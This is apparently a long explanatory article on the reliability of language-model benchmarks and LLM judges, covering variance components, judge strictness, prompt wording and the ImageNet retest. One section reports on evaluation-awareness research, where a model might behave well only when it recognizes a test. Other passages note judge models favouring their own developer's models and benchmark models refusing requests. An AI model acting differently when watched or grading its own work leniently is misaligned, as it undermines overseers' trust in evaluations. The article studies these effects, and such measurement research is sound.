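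MT-Bench needs 25 judges partly because there are only 30 questions. The variance between systems is 0.044, so for an Eρ² of 0.8, the relative error variance can be at most a quarter of that, or 0.011. The variance component for the interaction between systems and questions is 0.286. Divided by 30 questions, it contributes 0.0095, which leaves only about 0.0015 for error involving judges. With unlimited questions, three judges would be enough, but with 30 questions, even unlimited judges would only raise Eρ² to about 0.82. Anand recommends adding judges before questions, but the study's own calculation of the best MT-Bench design for a fixed number of gradings increases both. The best design is 30 questions and four judges for 120 gradings per system, and 108 questions and ten judges for 1,080. In both, each judge grades each answer once.

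Averaging judges reduces the error as the theory predicts. Anand randomly combined the judges into groups of two or three and estimated σ²(mj) again, treating each group's average as one judge. The new estimates were 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted values. Running one judge through two providers barely helps, because the disagreement between the two copies was only 1 to 5 percent of that between different current models.

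Changing the grading instruction can also raise the ceiling. Anand had used a general grading instruction for all the questions. Switching to MT-Bench's own instruction, which has a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same systems, questions and eight judges. (The six-judge panel has the same ceiling by coincidence.) The number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Most of the improvement came from larger differences between the systems' scores, since the error fell only slightly.

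The ceilings would be lower if Anand had counted only the 14 models as objects of measurement. On MT-Bench, more than half of the variance between systems came from differences between prompt configurations of the same model. Counting only the models lowers the nine-judge ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404.

Human graders have the same problem. On an older set of summaries that both people and language models had graded, Anand found that the ratio of the system-by-grader interaction to the variance between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for language models, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The comparison covers only one aspect of summary quality on one dataset, and Anand thinks it probably makes the language models look better than they are.

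### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Anand's preferred measure is the minimum detectable difference, which is the gap that two systems' scores must exceed to be significant at the usual 95 percent level:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

This is the margin of error for a paired comparison, including disagreement between judges. For the nine-judge panel on MT-Bench, it was 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale with 30 questions, one judge and one run. With all 80 questions it would be 0.54. Anand's variance components imply that unlimited questions would lower it only to about 0.47, because the judge alone contributes that much.

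The gains that researchers report are usually smaller. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers that used a judge to score answers and converted them to the 0–5 scale. The median was 0.28 points. Seventeen of the improvements were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17. All seventeen were below the full benchmark's detectable difference of 0.54, which is almost one point on MT-Bench's own scale. Nine of these papers gave their number of questions, and using that number did not change the result.

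The improvements may still be real, because a real gain can be smaller than the detectable difference. Even a true gain exactly equal to that difference would be significant only about half the time. The papers also used different judges and grading instructions from Anand's study. Their claims could be read more narrowly, as gains according to one named judge. Removing σ²(mj) for that narrower claim gives a detectable difference of about 0.25 points with 80 questions, which is still more than the median gain on MT-Bench.

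The error is large compared with the differences between systems ranked next to each other. Among the top ten systems in Anand's data, the true scores of neighbours differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average. A single judge would put two such neighbours in the wrong order 45 to 49 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and three judges would do little better.

### Asking which of two answers is better

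A judge can compare two answers and pick the better one instead of scoring each answer separately. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 normally work this way, and Anand tested the method in a smaller experiment. Four judges compared the answers of 12 systems with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions, judging every pair in both orders. For the 11 systems with complete data, the ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.

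But comparison adds another facet, the order in which the judge sees the answers. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If a benchmark always shows the systems' answers before the opponent's, an equal advantage for every system would leave the ranking unchanged. But the advantage varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. This variation is an interaction between system and order, and it can change the ranking. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes both the average advantage and the interaction.

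The ceiling of 0.986 is high largely because the systems were so unequal, and it does not mean that one judge is enough for any comparison. The systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and their win rates had a standard deviation of about 28 points. The interaction between systems and judges had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, but this is large compared with the gaps that researchers usually care about. The median gain in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points. With one judge and 500 questions, the smallest detectable difference was 10.1 points, and 70 percent of the published gains were too small to detect with the number of questions used in each comparison.

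The study's own variance components suggest that this comes mainly from the judge, although Anand attributes it to the small gains and the few hundred questions behind them. Adding a second judge lowers the detectable difference from 10.1 to 7.5 points, while unlimited questions would lower it only to about 9.2. These estimates are rough because they come from only 11 systems and four judges.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found large disagreements between language models used as judges. They had five language models judge 4,000 contests among nine models, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The contests came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. Kendall's τ between a judge's ranking and the human one was 0.89 for two of the judges, 0.67 for two others and 0.17 for the last. With only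 nine models, random errors could also have produced correlations this low, so the rankings alone don't prove that the judges had systematic preferences.

The results for each provider are stronger evidence. The table shows how far each judge's scores for a provider's models were above or below the human voters' scores, in points out of 100.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
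|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

All five judges rated Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than the voters did. The judges' ratings differed most from one another on Anthropic's models, and these differences are an example of the interaction σ²(mj). The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Haiku marked down Anthropic's models, so not every judge favoured its own company.

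Collecting more verdicts from the same judge often didn't help. The voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet could not reliably identify that favourite in 6 pairs, Opus in 8 and Luna in 16. The voters' favourite isn't necessarily the better model, and Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it a worse judge. Even so, one would expect this result if disagreement between judges limits a ranking more than the number of questions does.

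Repeating the test with the same judge would not reveal how much the ranking depends on the choice of judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges each assess ten models in ten identical runs. On Arena-Hard, the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict between any two runs on about 5 percent of the comparisons. These changes mostly averaged out over 500 questions, and the same models made up the top five in every run. But one Claude Sonnet judge disagreed with Gemini about the order of roughly 8 of the 45 pairs of models, and another disagreed about roughly 13.

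Ayyagari also drew up 15 orderings expected from the models' generations, price tiers and public rankings. Twelve held in all of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in all the runs of every judge. The judges' rankings were much more alike on AlpacaEval 2, with τ between 0.87 and 0.96, and some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may be due to answers that a length limit had cut off.

Interactions also let developers pick the judge or prompt that favours their own model. Averaging over several judges and prompts reduces the gain from doing so. In Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena data, a testing procedure designed around the variance components narrowed the possible range of such manipulation by about 43 percent.

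### When the wording decides which model comes first

Prompts can cause a similar problem, and they account for almost all the differences between models in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Safety evaluations would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, so researchers have looked for signs of this ability in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text.

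Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of tests with a probe. They record the model's activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then score how well this direction separates test-like texts from ordinary ones in another dataset, where 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect. Several studies have compared these scores across models to find out whether larger models are more aware of tests.

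Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the scores depend on prompt wording. Noël paired six announcements of a test with six descriptions of ordinary use and applied all 36 combinations to the same task texts. These are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) under three combinations that announce the test in the same words and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

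| Model size | Agent partway through a task | Service inside an app | Private chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.242 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| 3 billion | 0.189 | 0.247 | 0.186 |
| 7 billion | 0.217 | 0.130 | 0.188 |
| Average | 0.188 | 0.176 | 0.201 |

The averages are close together, so the main effect of the wording is small. But the largest model ranks first under one wording and last under another, and the smallest model ranks last in the agent version and first in the private-chat version. A researcher who used only the agent version would conclude that awareness increases with model size, while one who used only the private-chat version would conclude that it decreases.

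Noël chose these three examples for their contrast. The score rose with size in 21 of the 36 combinations and fell in the other 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results lie within the range Noël obtained by changing the wording. The differences are not just noise from the choice of texts, because when Noël divided the scoring texts into random halves, the trend for each wording was similar in both, with an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set.

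In the variance decomposition, the model accounts for 0.8 percent of the variance in the score. With one wording and one sample of texts, Eρ² is 0.018 and Φ is 0.014. Unlimited texts would raise Eρ² only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings with the original sample of texts would raise it to 0.541. That is still below 0.8 because the models' interactions with the texts remain. Collecting more data, the usual remedy, would therefore help very little here unless the data included more wordings.

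These estimates come from only four models, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Noël repeated the analysis on two other series of models. Eρ² was between 0.05 and 0.07 for six Qwen3 models, depending on the prompt format, and 0.263 for four OLMo-2 models. In both series, the variance from the interaction between model and wording was larger than the variance between models. But for OLMo-2, ten wordings would be enough to raise Eρ² to 0.8, which was impossible for Qwen2.5.

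### Why Eρ² depends on which models are compared

These coefficients vary so much partly because Eρ² depends on how far apart the models are in ability, as with the six models on MMLU-Pro. On MT-Bench, Anand's variance of 0.044 between systems and an interaction with judges of about 0.029 give the nine-judge ceiling of 0.600. If the systems' true scores were half as far apart, their variance would be a quarter as large, or 0.011, and the ceiling would be about 0.27. The minimum detectable difference would not change, because it depends only on the error.

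People mostly compare the best models with one another. When Anand restricted the analysis to ten leading models, the share of total variance due to differences between systems fell from 4.5 to 2.8 percent on MT-Bench. It fell from 16.6 to 1.9 percent on the questions Anand had selected for separating systems, but only from 19.2 to 15.7 percent on Arena-Hard. A benchmark that easily separates old models from new ones may therefore be nearly useless for choosing among the new ones.

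The coefficient can also rise without any improvement in the measurement. Noël estimated how well a single wording would support comparisons across families of models. With seven models from three families, the coefficient was 0.00002. Adding three models from a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised it to 0.640. But the SmolLM2 models all had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the families now differed in size as well. This made them easier to tell apart and increased the numerator. Noël rejected the higher figure as a measure of reliability.

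Eρ² is also imprecise when there are few models. Its numerator is a variance estimated from those models alone, so even thousands of questions do not make up for having only four models. If the models' true scores follow a bell curve and the test has no error, a 95 percent interval for their variance runs from about 0.3 to 14 times the estimate with four models, and from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate with 42. Measurement error widens both ranges.

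Anand reports the detectable difference first because it does not include σ²(m), the variance between systems, and its interaction components are estimated from tens of thousands of gradings. In Anand's data, the interval for the detectable difference was about 7 percent on either side of the estimate, while the interval for σ²(m) was wider than the estimate. A buyer or researcher can also compare the detectable difference directly with the gap between two models.

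The detectable difference in points can mislead when comparing benchmarks. It was 1.24 on Anand's selected questions and 0.63 on MT-Bench, which makes the selected questions look worse. But the systems' scores were also much more spread out on the selected questions. Divided by the standard deviation between systems, the detectable difference was 1.8 on Anand's questions and 2.7 on MT-Bench, so Anand's questions separated the systems better. A judge who gives every answer a 3 or a 4 will produce small errors in points without being any better at telling models apart.

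### Rankings that stay stable across prompts

Interactions between models and prompts are sometimes small. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that earlier research exaggerated them by scoring answers too rigidly. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual automatic method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Under this method, the rankings of four open models had an average correlation of 0.30 between templates. When a language model compared the written answers with the correct ones instead, the correlation rose to 0.92.

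Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under the automatic method, but only 0.005 when a language model judged the answers. The instability had come mostly from the automatic scoring, which penalized some models for the form of their answers under some templates. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave a rank correlation of 0.96 between templates, the same as the judge. The judge did not remove the instability on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

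Hua and colleagues also found that a second judge gave almost the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge. This is consistent with the large disagreements on Chatbot Arena, because choosing the better of two essays leaves much more room for taste than checking an answer against a known solution.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared prompts with subjects as sources of uncertainty in rankings. They used the results of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with 100 prompt variants. When they treated the prompts as a random sample, the models had clearly distinct ranks. When they treated the subjects as the random sample, many ranks overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The difference remained when they reduced the prompts to 57 to match the number of subjects. The ranking on MMLU is therefore uncertain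 mainly because models are strong in different subjects, such as law or biology, so a different choice of subjects would favour different models.

However, the stability across prompts in this analysis is for scores averaged over many prompts. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard deviation of the model-by-prompt interaction to a tenth of its single-prompt value. The ranking on a leaderboard that uses only one prompt can therefore be considerably less stable.

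Rewording the instructions to a judge can change many verdicts without changing the ranking. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each judge's instructions that people considered equivalent. Agreement between repeated runs with identical instructions was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Across the different versions, agreement fell to 0.28 for judgments in the style of MT-Bench, but the order of the models reversed only in some settings. A wording that makes the judge stricter with every model by the same amount lowers all their scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

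An interaction does not affect the ranking if it does not involve the models being ranked. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four judges score texts in 27 languages using nine prompting strategies. The texts were mostly human-written reference answers, so differences between the AI models being judged had almost no effect on the scores. The interaction between judge and strategy explained 5.6 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 1.2 percent for strategy alone. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score from one judge, Gemma 3, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered the average from another, Aya Expanse, by 0.32. If every model is scored by the same judge with the same strategy, such a shift adds only to absolute error.

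## Why shifts common to all models matter for score levels

A harder set of questions, a stricter judge or a less helpful prompt can lower every model's score, which leaves the ranking intact but can put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial AI service for scientists. Three language models graded all the results from 0 to 10. In the grading instructions, an 8 stands for work that a scientist in the field would accept after minor edits.

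The judges largely agreed on the order of the nine models. Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings are identical, was 0.955. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average score of 5.37, Grok 4.5 gave 6.24 and Qwen3.8 Max gave 6.38. Two of the nine models reached an average of 8 with Grok or Qwen as the judge, and none did with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22 percent of the results fully successful, and Qwen 49 percent. No human expert graded the results, so we can't tell from the study which judge sets the standard for an 8 correctly.

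The shift was not exactly the same for all nine models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of them, graded its own work much less strictly than the others' work. It ranked itself first, while the other two judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

The published error bars don't include differences in the judges' strictness, because Brueckner and colleagues calculated them by resampling the tasks. For the highest-scoring model, the choice of tasks gives a standard error of about 0.1 points. The three judges' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.3 points from strictness alone. This estimate is rough because it comes from only three judges, but it is about three times the standard error from the choice of tasks.

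### Why repeating the test does not reveal the shift

Suppose testers use one prompt, k, and one judge, j, and run the whole test several times. Leaving out interactions, the average score of model m in run r is

X(mr) = μ + ν(m) + ν(k) + ν(j) + e(r)

where e(r) is the chance variation of that run. The difference between two runs is e(1) − e(2). The effects of the prompt and the judge are the same in both runs, so they cancel, and agreement between runs measures only the noise. With more runs, the average settles ever more firmly on μ + ν(m) + ν(k) + ν(j), but the universe score is μ + ν(m).

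For example, a model might have a universe score of 62 when the pass mark is 60 and the judge is 4 points stricter than the average judge. Five runs could then give 58.4, 57.7, 58.2, 57.9 and 57.8, with a mean of 58.0 and a 95 percent interval from about 57.6 to 58.4. The testers would be very confident that the model fails, although it should pass.

Testing more models doesn't help to detect a shift common to all of them, because a strict judge grading good models can produce exactly the same table of scores as an average judge grading weaker ones. An interaction between judge and model would inflate the differences between the models' scores, but a common shift changes only the overall mean. It leaves Eρ² and all the variance components that the testers can estimate unchanged.

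To detect the shift, testers need a second judge or prompt, or an outside standard such as answers that experts have graded. Comparing two judges shows whether they differ in strictness, but testers need the outside standard to find out which judge is closer to the intended level.

### The ImageNet retest

The best-known case of a common shift comes from image recognition. Through the 2010s, researchers in that field measured progress largely by accuracy on ImageNet, a test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels. They then tested more than 60 models from a decade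 of research on both the original test set and the new one. These are some of the results, in percent correct.

| Model | Original set | New set | Change | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | −10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | −10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | −11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | −12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | −12.5 | 64 | 64 |

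Every model lost roughly 10 to 14 points, and few moved more than a place or two in the ranking. With a pass mark of 75 percent, PNASNet would pass by almost 8 points on the original images, but no model would pass on the new ones. Chance can't explain drops this large, because the 95 percent interval for a test of 10,000 images is at most one point either way.

Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new images because those images were slightly harder. If the drop had come from researchers' years of tuning models to the original images, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The results still did not rule out that tuning had contributed about equally to every model's drop.

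Small decisions about which images to include had a large effect on accuracy. The workers saw grids of photographs and picked those that belonged to a given category. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Average accuracy on the set that matched the selection frequencies of the original images was 11.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet. It was 3.2 points lower on the set that required a frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most frequently picked images. This 14-point range is about as large as the range among all the neural networks they tested from the years after AlexNet.

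Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so some confusing photographs got high selection frequencies by luck and passed the matching. They compare this to matching fair coins to coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair ones that landed heads each time, both groups have the same record, and only new flips will reveal the difference. The new images had looked slightly easier in the ratings used for the matching, but when the researchers collected new ratings from 40 workers per image, the selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that 3.6 (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

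A shift that affects all models does not necessarily affect people. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten categories, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and the new images. If the threshold is human accuracy, it may therefore stay the same while all the models' scores change, and whether the models are "better than humans" can depend on which of two nearly identical test sets the testers used.

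### Why rankings transfer better than scores

Later work, reviewed by Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, has mostly confirmed that rankings on image benchmarks carry over to new data while scores don't. In one study, 16 models trained on ImageNet kept nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks. In another, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, trained six well-known types of model on it from scratch, and found similar gains from one type to the next. Accuracy, however, fell sharply even after small changes to the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise using only the ranking on ImageNet, not the error rates, to draw conclusions about image classification in general.

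*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, goes further and calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. But it doesn't extend this to language models, because their developers train them on different text, and models whose training text more closely resembles the test have an advantage. The essay recommends training all the models on the same material from the task before testing them, and *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that rankings agree better after such training. The essay also says that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.

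Difficulty can also change rankings. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, divided the questions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, into ten parts by difficulty and compared 125 models on each part. The standard deviation of a model's score across the parts was typically 12.5 points out of 100, compared with 1.2 for random parts of the same size. The ranking differed from the usual one by more than chance in seven of the ten parts. Two of the best models had the same score on the full test, but one did better on the easy questions and the other on the hard ones.

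Other properties of the questions changed the scores but had little effect on the ranking. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Kovatchev and Lease sorted the questions into ten parts by how much human annotators disagreed about the answers. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, but the ranking differed significantly in only one part. They compared just ten models, which may have made the ranking look more stable. Overall, they concluded that the choice of data affects rankings less than it affects scores. This pattern was unusually clear on ImageNet.

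### How much judges differ in strictness

When the answers are essays or conversations, the judge's strictness can matter as much as the difficulty of the questions. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models grade one another and themselves. One of their benchmarks was MindEval, in which the models talk to simulated patients about mental health and receive scores from 1 to 5. Four of the five judges put the models in exactly the same order:

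| Model | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.67 | 4.05 | 4.72 | 4.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.51 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.49 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.29 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.38 | 2.32 | 1.69 | 1.74 |

If a clinic required a score of 3.5, four models would pass with Llama as the judge, three with GPT or Gemini, and one with Claude. Qwen, the fifth judge, would also pass four, but it ranked GPT-5.2 first. The shift between judges is only partly common to all models. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 is 0.16 points with Llama as the judge and 1.45 with Claude as the judge, a sizeable interaction that doesn't change the order.

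On MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, the judges' offsets had a variance between 0.34 and 0.95 on the scale from 1 to 10. Zhu and colleagues calculated these offsets separately for each model, so they combine a judge's general strictness with its reaction to that particular model. The two can be separated using the published average scores for each judge and model. The variance components are about 0.34 for strictness, σ²(j), 0.33 for the interaction between models and judges, σ²(mj), and 0.44 for the models, σ²(m). If we ignore error from the choice of questions, Eρ² is 0.57 and Φ is 0.40 with one judge, and they rise to 0.87 and 0.77 with five. Five models and five judges are too few for exact figures, but on this benchmark general strictness seems to add about as much error as favouritism does.

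A judge's strictness depends on the task, so measuring it once and subtracting it from all later scores would not reliably correct for it. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the strictest on MindEval.

### Rotating the judges

*CyclicJudge* describes a way to divide the grading among several judges without increasing the number of gradings. Testers shuffle the questions, which prevents one judge from getting all the mathematics questions, for instance, and then assign them to the judges in turn. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge grades 16. Every model gets the same mixture of strict and lenient grading. The judges' offsets from the panel's average add up to zero, so the result estimates the score that the whole panel would have given.

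Zhu and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using a panel. Let N be the total number of gradings a model receives, σ²(r) the variation between a model's answers to the same question, σ²(e) the remaining noise and σ²(J) the variance of the judges' offsets for that model. With five judges, the error variances, apart from the part due to the choice of questions, are

random judge for each answer: [σ²(r) + σ²(J) + σ²(e)] / N

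all five judges for each answer: [5σ²(r) + σ²(e)] / N

judges in rotation: [σ²(r) + σ²(e)] / N

Choosing judges at random leaves some imbalance between strict and lenient ones. Having all five grade each answer removes the imbalance, but the same number of gradings then covers only a fifth as many answers. Rotating the judges avoids both problems. In simulations on MT-Bench with five gradings per question, the top model under rotation differed from the full panel's in 20 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent when all five judges graded each answer, 33 percent with random judges and 51 percent with a single judge.

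With a single judge, that figure stayed near 50 percent even with 50 gradings per question. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's offset, but only the part of the offset that differs between models can change the winner. The part common to all models shifts their scores without changing their order, so the ranking simulations don't measure it. Rotation reduces both parts.

Rotation also can't correct an error that all the judges share. If all five are too lenient by a point, the score is a point too high. And if the five are only a sample of the judges one would accept, the score still depends on which five were chosen. This adds a variance of σ²(j)/5, which on MT-Bench gives a standard error of about 0.26 points, compared with 0.58 for a single judge.

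### Seven language models scoring the same texts

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) provides a larger estimate of differences in strictness. The objects of measurement are transcripts of 1,946 conference calls in which managers of large American companies answered questions from financial analysts. The facet is the language model, and seven models from different companies each scored every transcript on 13 measures, such as how positive or how uncertain the managers sounded.

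Averaged over the measures, differences between the texts made up 34.4 percent of the variance in scores. Systematic differences between the scorers, such as one model giving every text a higher uncertainty score than another model does, made up 33.4 percent. The other 32.2 percent was interaction between scorers and texts, and noise. With these average shares, a single scorer would have an Eρ² of about 0.52 and a Φ of 0.34.

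With all seven scorers, Eρ² averaged 0.84 over the measures, and Φ averaged 0.72. Ten of the 13 measures reached the conventional standard of 0.8 for ranking the texts, but only five did so for their absolute scores. These are some of the values:

| Measure | Eρ², seven scorers | Φ, seven scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Integrity | 0.76 | 0.51 |
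| Share of specific words | 0.49 | 0.22 |

For uncertainty, the two coefficients imply that differences in how high the scorers scored overall accounted for roughly three fifths of all the variance. An investor could use the average of the seven scores to find the companies whose managers sounded least certain, but should not rely much on whether a company scored above some fixed value.

More exact instructions did not remove the shifts. For the last measure in the table, the models had to count names, dates, amounts of money and similar details, then divide the total by the number of words. The median count of these details ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models' word counts were also wrong, ranging from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the correct word counts, the average rank correlation between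 scorers rose from 0.23 to 0.47, so it seems better to use ordinary software for such arithmetic.

The scores for political risk depended heavily on what each model counted as a risk. Two models gave more than 99 percent of the calls a score of exactly zero, while the other five scored 12 to 42 percent of them above zero. One of the two mentioned a discussion of import tariffs when explaining its score for a call by the retailer Best Buy, but still gave the call a zero. OpenAI's model gave it 0.75. The study excludes the two models from its results for political risk, but a user who relied on one of them alone would have concluded that hardly any company faced political risk.

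### When common shifts change rankings

Common shifts cancel in a ranking only if every model faces the same conditions. Two of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested on MT-Bench show what happens otherwise. These are their scores from two of the judges:

| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 6.90 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.62 | 8.58 | 1.04 |

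Gemini gave both Claude and Llama about 1.7 points more than GPT did, so for this pair the difference between the judges is almost purely a common shift. Claude leads by one point with either judge, and the other three judges also put it ahead. But if Claude's developer had used GPT as the judge and Llama's developer had used Gemini, the published scores would have been 7.91 and 8.58, and Llama would have appeared better. The gap between the published scores is Claude's lead minus the difference between the judges, or about 1.0 − 1.7 = −0.7, and adding more questions would not correct it.

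Different questions have the same effect. PNASNet scored 72.2 percent on the new ImageNet images, and the much older VGG-19 scored 74.2 percent on the original ones. A reader who compared these numbers from separate papers would conclude that VGG-19 was better, although PNASNet was ahead by 9 to 10 points on each set. A table of scores from developers' own announcements can combine several such shifts, since one developer may allow more attempts at each question, include worked examples in the prompt or, for agents, use a better scaffold. A judge's general bias toward the first answer also gives one model an advantage if that model's answers always come first.

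Models can also end up being scored on different questions from the same test. Some models in *K-Bench* refused requests on safety grounds. If each model's average had covered only the requests it accepted, the averages would have referred to different sets of tasks, and a model might have gained by refusing hard ones. Brueckner and colleagues therefore dropped the 22 of their original 200 sessions that at least one model did not complete. As a result, the benchmark provides no information about requests close to a safety limit.

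They kept runs that ended early, for example because the model had filled its working memory. These runs scored 2.18 on average, compared with 6.73 for the rest, and made up more than half of the runs for two of the weakest models. Excluding the early-ended runs as technical failures would have raised those two models' scores while hardly affecting the best models.

Comparing two models on the same task also cancels the judge's strictness if the same judge grades both results. Brueckner and colleagues had 534 such pairs of results for any two models. GPT-5.6 Sol won 39 percent of its pairs against Claude Opus 5, lost 22 percent and tied the rest. However, pairing does not cancel favouritism. GPT-5.6 Sol judged a third of these pairs, and its average score for Claude was almost two points lower than the other judges', so Brueckner and colleagues treat first place as undecided.

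### Equal shifts that are unequal in percentage points

Whether a shift is common to all models also depends on the scale used to measure scores. A harder test can't affect all models equally in percentage points if some score close to 0 or 100; a model at 5 percent, for example, can't lose ten points.

Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The log-odds of a proportion p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are 0 at 50 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent, and they have no upper or lower limit. The table shows how the scores of two models, one at 50 percent and one at 90 percent, change if a different prompt lowers or raises both by exactly 1 in log-odds.

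| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 90.0% | 40.0 |
| Less helpful (−1 in log-odds) | 26.9% | 76.8% | 49.9 |
| More helpful (+1 in log-odds) | 73.1% | 96.1% | 23.0 |

The less helpful prompt lowers A's score by 23 points and B's by only 13. In log-odds this is purely a main effect of the prompt, but in percentage points the same results also contain an interaction. If the original and the less helpful prompt are the only acceptable ones, the main effect is ±9.1 points and the interaction ±2.5 points, so σ²(k) is about 82 and σ²(mk) about 6.1. A test that uses one of the two prompts has a relative error of 2.5 points for these models.

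Yet B must be ahead under every prompt, because its log-odds stay higher than A's when the same number is subtracted from both, and higher log-odds always mean a higher percentage. A shift that is equal in log-odds can therefore add to the relative error variance without reversing the order of any two models.

A small interaction can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose model C scores 70 and model D 71 under one prompt, while C scores 71 and D 70 under another. The interaction effects are half a point in either direction, so σ²(mk) is 0.25, less than a twentieth of its value for A and B, but the order of C and D depends entirely on the prompt. Relative error variance measures how much the distances between models change, and whether a change reverses two models depends on how far apart they were. A change of scale can create or remove interactions that leave the order of models the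 same, but it can't remove a reversal as long as higher scores remain higher on the new scale.

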